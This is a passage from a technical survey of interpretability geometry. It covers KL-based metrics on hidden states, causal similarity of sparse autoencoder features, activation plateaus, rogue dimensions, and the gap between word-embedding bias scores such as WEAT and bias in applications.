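At the output layer, the KL divergence that a small change causes depends on the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities, Cov_s(u). A change δ in a hidden state changes the normalized final state by about Jδ, and substituting this gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ  with  G = Jᵀ Cov_s(u) J

The matrix G is a metric that measures the size of small changes by their effect on the prediction. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the later layers treat separately, and each eigenvalue is proportional to the KL divergence caused by a small step of fixed length along its eigenvector. Ordinary lengths and angles would match this metric only if all the eigenvalues were equal.

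The eigenvalues of G are very unequal in real models. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the metric's weight, was between 2% and 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2%, or about eight of 4,096 dimensions, but this result comes from an approximation that kept only the 50 strongest directions.

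The formula is accurate for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted with measured KL divergence in 99 cases from 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changing activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. Picozzi also tested whether ten models place the same pairs of contexts close together. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between output distributions but 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations, as one would expect if training only partly determines the hidden coordinates.

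*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured the size of a perturbation at each layer of a language model. The perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last. Where it levelled off, its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means proportional.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the uneven stretching matters at the step sizes that steering requires. They steered verbs from one form to another, such as "run" to "runs", either by stepping along the concept's gradient or by correcting each step with G. The gradient is the best direction if equal steps in all directions change the output distribution equally. When both methods reached the same probability for the target form, the uncorrected steps had disturbed the distribution over unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2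 small, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. The difference was not significant at the deepest layers they tried in the two larger models. These factors are far smaller than the range of the eigenvalues. The correction helps only to the extent that a concept's gradient is spread over directions with different eigenvalues, so a gradient along a single eigenvector needs no correction.

### When two features have the same effect

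Sparse autoencoder features add a complication, because each has an activation as well as a direction. Suvorikova and colleagues work out how the two combine. Let F be the part of the model that turns the activation vector a(x) into an output such as the logits. Ablating feature j changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x))

They define the causal similarity of two features j and k as the cosine of these output changes, taken over all inputs at once:

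s(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

where E is the average over inputs. To first order, eⱼ(x) ≈ −hⱼ(x) J(x) dⱼ, where J(x) is now the Jacobian of F at that input. Suppose J is the same for every input. It can then come out of the averages:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] = E[hⱼhₖ] (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ)  and  E‖eⱼ‖² = E[hⱼ²] ‖Jdⱼ‖²

Dividing gives the main result:

s(j, k) = ( E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]) ) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

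The first factor is the co-activation of the two features, which lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative. The second is the cosine of their directions after the later layers have transformed them. The decoder cosine, cos(dⱼ, dₖ), does not appear in either factor. It can substitute for the second if J preserves the angle between the two directions, but it contains no information about the first.

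Suvorikova and colleagues prove this independence with two small constructions, both of which reconstruct the activations perfectly.

- **Cosine 1, co-activation 0.** All activations lie along one direction g, so a = zg for some non-negative z. One feature is active when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2, and both have the direction g. They are never active together, so their causal similarity is 0.
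- **Cosine 0, co-activation 1.** All activations have the form a = z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One feature has the direction g₁, the other g₂, and both have the activation z. If J sends g₁ and g₂ to the same output change, their causal similarity is 1.

This definition of causal similarity is narrower than the everyday idea of having the same effect. Two features that both promote "Rome", but in different contexts, get a causal similarity of 0 because no input shows both effects. To find out whether two features do the same thing when active, a researcher needs only the second factor.

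When computed from raw logits, the measure also depends on the output layer's arbitrary shift, which adds the same amount to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measure can therefore be 0 for two features with exactly opposite effects on the probabilities. Subtracting the average logit change from each effect removes this dependence.

In a real model, J changes with the input and the factorization no longer holds. For example, suppose two features always have an activation of 1. On half of the inputs, both raise a logit difference by 1, and on the other half, one raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Their co-activation is 1 and their effects are parallel or opposite on every input, but their causal similarity is 0.

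Co-activation also stops being an upper limit on causal similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues replace it with a version that weights each input by how strongly the output responds to the two features on that input. Suppose two features are active together on 1% of inputs and each is active alone on another 10%, always with an activation of 1. Their co-activation is 0.01/0.11 = 0.09. If the output is ten times as sensitive to them on the shared inputs, the weighted version is 1/1.1 = 0.91, so causal similarity can be as high as 0.91.

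The derivation also assumes small ablations, but removing a feature completely can be a large step. The first-order error is at most ½Hh², where h is the feature's activation and H bounds the curvature of F along the whole path of the ablation. The error can be large even if the curvature is zero at the starting point. For example, F(z) = z + 10z³ has a slope of 1 and no curvature at zero, so the first-order formula predicts that a step to −1 changes the output by −1, but the actual change is −11.

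### Perturbations of equal length

Researchers tested whether length predicts effect before they had measured G in language models. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their imperfect SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Over 2 million tokens of text, the reconstructions in the residual stream caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee described the reconstruction errors as pathological because SAEs seemed to make systematic mistakes in the directions that mattered.

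The explanation lay largely in how the random vectors were distributed. Gurnee's pointed in all directions equally often, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model is 100 times as sensitive to one coordinate as to another. Its average sensitivity to noise spread evenly over the two is (100 + 1)/2, or 50.5. If real activations have nine times as much variance along the more sensitive coordinate, the model's average sensitivity to noise of the same length that follows their distribution is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1, or 90.1.

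Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two such baselines. One used the difference between two real activations, neither the original. The other used the difference between two artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for evenly spread noise, but both new baselines caused KL divergence much closer to that of the SAE errors. The values were nearly the same at layer 6, though the gap varied considerably at other layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarizes this work as showing that the effect disappears, a somewhat stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

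The same correction weakened an earlier result. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. But the step from activation x to activation y is y − x, which subtracts the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction itself had a large effect. Without it, real and artificial directions hardly differed in their effect. Because of this, the 2024 post was later edited to express less confidence in the result.

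Lee and Heimersheim also examined SAEs that others had trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation vector. These SAEs' reconstructions are typically further from the original vectors but change the predictions less, because training pushed the errors into directions that the later layers mostly ignore.

### Activation plateaus

All these tests held the length of a perturbation fixed. Heimersheim and Mendel increased it gradually. They took the residual stream vector near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping the vector's own length constant. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, then rose quickly. A vector with a cosine of only 0.77 to the original thus produced almost the same prediction. When the starting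 vectors were artificial, there was no comparable range of angles over which the prediction barely changed.

Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance for small steps, so its curve starts flat for any smooth model. The artificial starting points control for this, and the plateaus also appear when researchers measure ordinary distances in the last layer. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern as large regions of activation space within which all points lead to very similar outputs.

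In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to particular components of GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved an early activation from its value for the first text to its value for the second. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there. Each further layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed at their average removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalization behaved almost identically to the original.

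They also computed the Jacobian of each MLP along the path. Its norm rose sharply at the jump, exactly where the activations in later layers were changing fastest. J is therefore far from constant even between two versions of the same short text. The Jacobian at a real activation can correctly predict a weak response to small steps but fail to predict a jump slightly further along. Lee and Heimersheim mention further evidence of this limit from Jack Lindsey, who found that ablating an SAE feature affects GPT-like models much more than doubling it. The two steps have equal lengths and opposite directions, so the formula with G assigns them the same KL divergence.

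Matching the geometry of real activations does not guarantee a plateau as pronounced as theirs either. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by swapping each active SAE feature of a real activation for another, matching how often the features are active and their cosines with the strongest feature. They moved real activations towards various targets and noted the step at which the last layer changed fastest. This step averaged 43.5 for the artificial targets, close to the 41.1 for real ones and well before the 52.5 for random ones. Artificial targets that matched only how often features are active averaged 49.6. Differences in distance to the targets explain part of the gap, and every direction of movement included subtracting the original activation. When the researchers started from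 the artificial activations instead, the plateaus were less pronounced than those of real activations.

One theory of plateaus starts from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Each active feature then slightly triggers others. The model needs to suppress this interference while still responding to real features, so it should be less sensitive to a mixture of feature directions than to a single feature direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

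They obtained candidate directions by averaging differences between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they rotated an early activation towards one, the other or a mixture, and recorded how far they had to go before the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then fitted the exponent p in

r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ = 1

where r₁ and r₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, each as a fraction of the size that is enough on its own. With p = 2 the boundary is an ellipse and mixtures are as effective as pure directions. A higher p means that mixtures must be larger.

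On Gemma-2-9B, the mean exponent was 2.42 for sentence-pair directions, 2.28 for the directions of frequently active SAE features, and 2.21 for directions optimized for a large downstream effect. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, principal components, and differences between randomly paired activations. The results for sentence pairs held in all six models, at several layers, and with KL divergence as the measure.

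The effect is consistent but modest. For two directions, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one. That is about 6% larger for p = 2.42, and at most 41% larger for any p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their exponents are underestimates, because candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the tested directions rotated away from the true ones.

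If they are right, no single quadratic form like G can describe the whole response. A quadratic form in d dimensions has at most d independent eigenvectors, so it can't make more than d feature directions all more effective than their mixtures. The experiment doesn't establish why models behave this way. They might instead have learned general robustness, or might push unusual activations back towards the region where real ones lie. In preliminary searches, some directions with a high exponent did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone does not identify a feature.

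### Rogue dimensions

A few very large coordinates can determine the cosine similarity between two hidden states, whatever later layers do, because cosine adds up one term per coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated each coordinate's share of the average cosine for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates per layer. Three coordinates supplied 97% of the average in GPT-2's last layer, and a single one supplied more than 99% in two late layers of XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two otherwise unrelated tokens that both had a value of 180 there would have a cosine of about 0.99.

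A large constant coordinate would push all cosines towards 1 without changing their order. To test whether rogue dimensions also determine which tokens look similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most to similarity and recomputed the cosines. The table shows how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

| | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
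|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, initial embeddings | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, last layer | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In the late layers, a handful of coordinates carried most of the information about which tokens were similar. These coordinates responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs elsewhere.

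Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models rely on the same few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. They set each coordinate to zero in turn, in each of the last four layers, and averaged the resulting KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. The rescaling freedom at the output layer allows this mismatch, because a coordinate can be huge in the hidden states but have little effect on the output if the weights that multiply it are correspondingly small.

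They recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a large sample of text. Across four sets of human ratings of word similarity, this brought the cosines closer to human judgement in almost every layer. Late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, then did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary greatly from token to token.

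Standardizing makes cosines better at predicting what people consider similar, but Timkey and van Schijndel did not test whether it makes them better at predicting the effects of interventions. There is little reason to expect it to make cosines reliable for this, because standardizing gives every coordinate equal variance, while according to the measured metrics a small fraction of directions has most of the effect on the output.

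### Variance and function

A feature can also be easy to miss because it accounts for little of the variation in the activations, even though the model depends on it. Cosine similarities, principal components and most visualizations mainly reflect high-variance features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this in networks where they knew how much each feature mattered.

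In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, so the features were equally important, each for one output. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained far more of the variance, and a plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that corresponded entirely to it. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard one.

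Learning order explains some of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, those output earlier generally explained more variance.

They then checked that the low-variance directions control the output by steering along the difference between the average activations with and without each feature. Moving along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy answer on every test input without changing any hard answer. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the steps were extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took much smaller steps than flipping the easy ones.

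Low variance therefore went with high sensitivity per unit of length, as in the lower row of the first table. If the first coordinate represents the easy feature and the second the hard one, the states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the network answers one of its two questions in opposite ways for the two states.

Simple features do not always have inflated shares, so a researcher cannot correct for this bias by assuming that they do. In networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the bias slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. Image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. They represented colour more strongly than shape when the images contained several objects and the network had to report relations between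 them.

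## Word-embedding bias and behaviour in use

In 2016, researchers began to measure gender stereotypes using the angles between word vectors. Much of the work that followed tried to remove the stereotypes from the vectors, assuming that systems using them would then treat people more fairly. Few studies tested that assumption before 2020.

The vectors came from algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed embedding based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Developers fed these embeddings into a separate system, such as a hate-speech detector, and trained that system for its task.

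### Reading bias from angles

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a word2vec embedding with 300 dimensions, trained on Google News. Vector arithmetic on it completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To measure such patterns, the researchers needed a direction for gender. The difference between "she" and "he" is one candidate and the difference between "woman" and "man" is another, but the two are not parallel, partly because words have several senses ("man the station"). They therefore took ten such pairs and found the direction g that accounts for most of the variance in the ten differences. Their score for a set N of words that should be neutral is

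DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where the sum runs over the words w in N and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the score for 327 occupations was 0.08. Vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would score about 0.05. Positions along the line from "he" to "she" agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of which occupations are stereotyped (a rank correlation of 0.51) and strongly with positions in a GloVe embedding (0.81).

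Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which became the most common score. They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w has an association

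s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an invented case with two career words as X, two family words as Y, male words as A, and female words as B.

| | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| executive | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
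| salary | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| home | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| wedding | 0.15 | 0.23 | −0.08 |

The means of s are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is 0.073, and d is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. A permutation test regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four words allow only six groupings, so the smallest possible p-value here is 1/6; real tests use longer lists.

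The effect size measures how consistently the two sets differ, but indicates little about how large the difference is. If all four associations were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.92, but a system using the vectors might respond much less to the difference.

In a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were more associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Across 50 occupations, a related score for an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. Like the crowd ratings, these results show that the angles between vectors reflect human opinion and the labour market, but they do not involve any system that uses the vectors for a task.

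### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a method for removing the bias. It subtracts the component along g from each neutral word's vector and rescales the vector to unit length. It then adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. The method brings DirectBias to zero by construction.

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0), and "nurse", "receptionist" and "captain" have the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). After the correction, they are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). All three have a cosine of 0 with g, but "nurse" and "receptionist" now have the same vector, and "captain" still points the opposite way. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of such indirect bias. They had noticed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender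 direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this grouping survives in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given only the corrected vectors split them into two groups that matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the original bias of 88.88% of 4,000 others, down from 98.25% before the correction. The classifier recovered even more, 96.53%, with a second method, which trains GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can then drop.

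The correction therefore changed the score far more than it changed the information in the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a system for screening job applications could still learn to favour men from words that are merely associated with other male-stereotyped words. They did not train such a system. Their clusters and classifiers show that the information can be read from the vectors, but it remains unknown whether an application would use it.

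### Bias scores and application bias

Researchers call a bias measure intrinsic if it is computed from the vectors alone, and extrinsic if it compares how well a finished application works for different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether intrinsic measures predict extrinsic ones. They knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this, although they counted 34 papers from major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to sentences.

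Measuring a correlation requires embeddings with many levels of bias, so the researchers used two methods to lower and raise it. The first changes the training text. Deleting some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, and deleting sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. The deletions never exceeded 5% of the data. The second method, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training. It lowers the bias by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and raises it by doing the reverse. The researchers avoided subtracting a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves most of a word's neighbours unchanged.

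They applied both methods to word2vec and to fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the fragments of the word. For each resulting embedding they computed WEAT scores, trained an application with the embedding held fixed, and measured the application's bias. There were three tasks:

- **English coreference resolution**, which decides whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with a matching version that has "she". Bias is the drop in performance on the sentences that contradict a stereotype.
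- **English hate-speech detection** on tweets. The researchers labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither, and compared performance across the targets.
- **Spanish hate-speech detection**, with separate tests for tweets directed at women and at migrants. The existing Spanish WEAT was a literal translation in which most of the science and art nouns were grammatically feminine, so the researchers wrote new lists that balance grammatical gender.

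They computed each gap for both precision (the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Few combinations of task, embedding and measure showed a positive correlation between WEAT and the gap, whereas all of them would if WEAT were a generally useful predictor.

| | Positive correlations | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate for word2vec, in both precision and recall | None significant for fastText |
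| English hate speech, gender | Moderate for recall, with Attract-Repel | Moderate negative for recall, with deleted sentences; none for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision, with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | For recall, with fastText and deleted sentences | Negative for precision, with word2vec |

The Spanish tests had fewer data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the one positive result for migrants is noise. Even the unmodified embeddings produced opposite gender gaps in the English hate-speech task. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The researchers concluded that developers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias, and should test the application itself.

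Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two kinds of measure had mostly tracked different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer than the arts to male words, while WinoBias tests whether a system associates physicians with men. Both concern gender, but an embedding could encode stereotypes about school subjects and not about jobs.

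They repeated the English experiments with word lists drawn from the test sets. For WinoBias, these were its stereotypically male and female occupations, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". Across 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, the rank correlations between WEAT and the WinoBias gap were 0.83 to 0.91, for both word2vec and fastText. With the standard WEAT lists, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11.

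In hate-speech detection, WEAT correlated only weakly with the gaps in precision and recall, even when its words were matched to the task. Katô and Miyao chose words typical of hateful tweets and of each group, and added a comparison between tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English. All eight correlations had the sign the researchers' reasoning predicts, but the largest was 0.33 and only that one was statistically significant. They suggest that hate-speech detection differs in kind from pronoun resolution. Resolving "he" in a WinoBias sentence essentially means linking a pronoun to an occupation, which is nearly the comparison that WEAT makes. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole tweet, so the presence of a hateful word isn't enough to decide it.

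The high correlations are less surprising because Katô and Miyao changed the bias of each embedding with an expanded version of the word lists they used to score it. In the matched condition, Attract-Repel moved "physician" relative to "he" and "she", and then both WEAT and WinoBias measured the effects. In the unmatched condition, it moved words from the standard lists. The two conditions therefore differ in both the manipulation and the measurement, and the experiment can't separate the two.

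### What a correlation across models can show

These studies are closer to interventions than most correlational work is, because the researchers deliberately changed the embeddings and kept the application's training data the same. A strong correlation, such as the one for WinoBias, is good evidence that moving these words in this way changes what the trained system does. It is weaker evidence about embeddings that differ for other reasons. Katô and Miyao make a related point about an earlier comparison of 19 pre-trained language models, none of which had been debiased. Such models also differ in size, data and training method, any of which could affect both the score and the behaviour.

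A strong correlation between two bias measures also doesn't show that a score of zero on one means zero on the other. In Katô and Miyao's results, the correlation was about 0.9, but embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A developer who reduced bias only until the WEAT score reached 0 would still have shipped a biased system.

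A lack of correlation is just as easy to overinterpret. Suppose that one method of changing the embeddings gives three systems with WEAT scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and performance gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points, while another gives the same scores with gaps of 6, 4 and 2. The pooled correlation is zero, although the embedding affects the gap in every case. The English recall results had this form. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also trained a new application on every embedding, so the application's weights could compensate for changes to the embedding, for instance by amplifying a difference that the embedding had shrunk. A single score for the whole system can't reveal this. To find out whether an application uses a particular direction, researchers have to change the vectors while keeping the application's weights fixed.

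### Word frequency

Cosines also depend on how common a word is. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, examined BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences in which experts had marked whether a shared word had the same meaning, as in "avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball". They classified the meanings as the same if the cosine of the word's two vectors exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. Among the most frequent words, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above the threshold. Common words have more senses, but frequency still lowered the cosine after the researchers controlled for the number of senses. Frequency also lowered the cosine between different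 words after they controlled for human similarity ratings.

Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and computed the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a word's vectors spread over a larger region, a smaller share of them may lie within the narrow angle around another vector that people would count as similar. They give a formal argument for this only in two dimensions. A linear correction for frequency raised the explained variance in human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

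A bias score has the same problem because it subtracts one average cosine from another. Suppose a word is equally related to "he" and "she" and should have a cosine of 0.50 with each. If the greater frequency of "he" lowers its cosine to 0.45, the word looks biased towards women by 0.05. In the English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*).

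One study tested whether word frequency distorts bias measures in static embeddings by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia at random. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys the associations between words, so a sound measure should show no bias that varies from word to word. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, the average bias moved towards men as words became more frequent, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words appeared slightly male with word2vec and female with GloVe. The direction of the error depends on the algorithm and the word being tested, so a fixed allowance for the frequency of "he" would not correct it.

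WEAT offers partial protection because it compares two sets of target words, so an error that is the same for both sets cancels out. If frequency shifts common words 0.04 towards men but does not shift rare words, comparing two lists of common words still gives the right difference. Comparing common career words with rare family words, however, would show a gap of 0.04 without any stereotype in the text. The effect size, d, could then be large, because the gap is divided by a standard deviation that may be small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites an earlier criticism of WEAT, a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias.

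Valentini and colleagues recommend instead counting how much more likely a word is to occur near female words than near male ones. In shuffled text, this measure showed a slight male skew but no clear dependence on word frequency. However, it measures bias in a body of text, so using it to learn about a model would require the model's training data.

### Moving tokens along semantic axes

The studies of bias scores changed embeddings and then trained new systems. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) instead changed one token's embedding in a finished language model and kept all other weights the same, to test whether the cosine between two directions predicts the side effects of moving a token along one of them.

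The 28 semantic axes included kind–cruel, soft–hard and foolish–wise. Each was calculated from ten pairs of antonyms by taking the normalized difference between the two words' vectors in the model's embedding matrix and averaging across the pairs. Many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated words on the same scales, pairs of scales with correlated ratings also tended to have aligned axes in Gemma-3-12B, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two patterns.

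The intervention adds a multiple of an axis d, scaled to unit length, to the embedding w of a token:

w′ = w ± 0.35 ‖w‖ d

and then restores the original length ‖w‖. The researchers chose 0.35 because preliminary tests showed that the model's output stayed coherent and the word kept its definition. They then asked the model about a different axis. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". The measure was the probability of "kind" as a share of the combined probability of the two words, averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of presentation.

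Some of the expected effect follows from geometry alone. Before the rescaling, the step changes the token's cosine with a second axis by 0.35 times the cosine between the axes, or about 0.1 for a pair with a cosine of 0.3. The average side effect rose roughly in proportion to the cosine in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the later layers could have ignored or transformed the change. In the smallest model, side effects averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models, but the relation remained clear. It also appeared, somewhat more weakly, in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

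General damage to the token is an unlikely explanation, because all the steps had the same length and damage would not grow with the cosine between the moved axis and the tested one. Here a static measure predicts the effect of an intervention, and several features of the experiment favour that outcome. The model is asked about association, so the task resembles a comparison of word vectors, as WinoBias does. The prompt contains the antonyms that define the tested axis, so moving "winter" also makes it more like one of the words offered as an answer. Each result is an average over many words and phrasings, which is weak evidence of how one word in one sentence would respond. Like a logit difference, the output measure also misses any shift of probability to other tokens.

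The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch whitens embeddings so that most pairs of concepts become nearly perpendicular. Applying that whitening to the Gemma embeddings lowered the average correlation between a word's position on an axis and its human rating by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the overlaps between axes carry meaning, which whitening discards. They acknowledge that whitening also reduces side effects, so someone who wants to change only one property may accept a weaker match with human ratings.

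### Bias scores and current language models

The older tests are harder to apply to language models because a word's vector changes with its context and outside researchers often can't see the vectors. An early adaptation of WEAT placed words in nearly empty template sentences and compared the sentence vectors. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a growing shift from such comparisons to prompting the models.

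Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, compared prompt-based and embedding-based measures of bias. Their prompt asks a model to label each word in a list with one of two names or groups. The score is 1 if the model gives "Julia" every wedding word and "Ben" every office word, and 0 if the split is even. A second set of prompts asks for decisions, such as which of two invented people should lead a workshop on management and which one on weddings. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, the prompted associations correlated with embedding-based scores but predicted the decisions better. Ordinary questionnaires can miss such bias. On a standard benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous questions, yet in one association task it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative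 words to "black".

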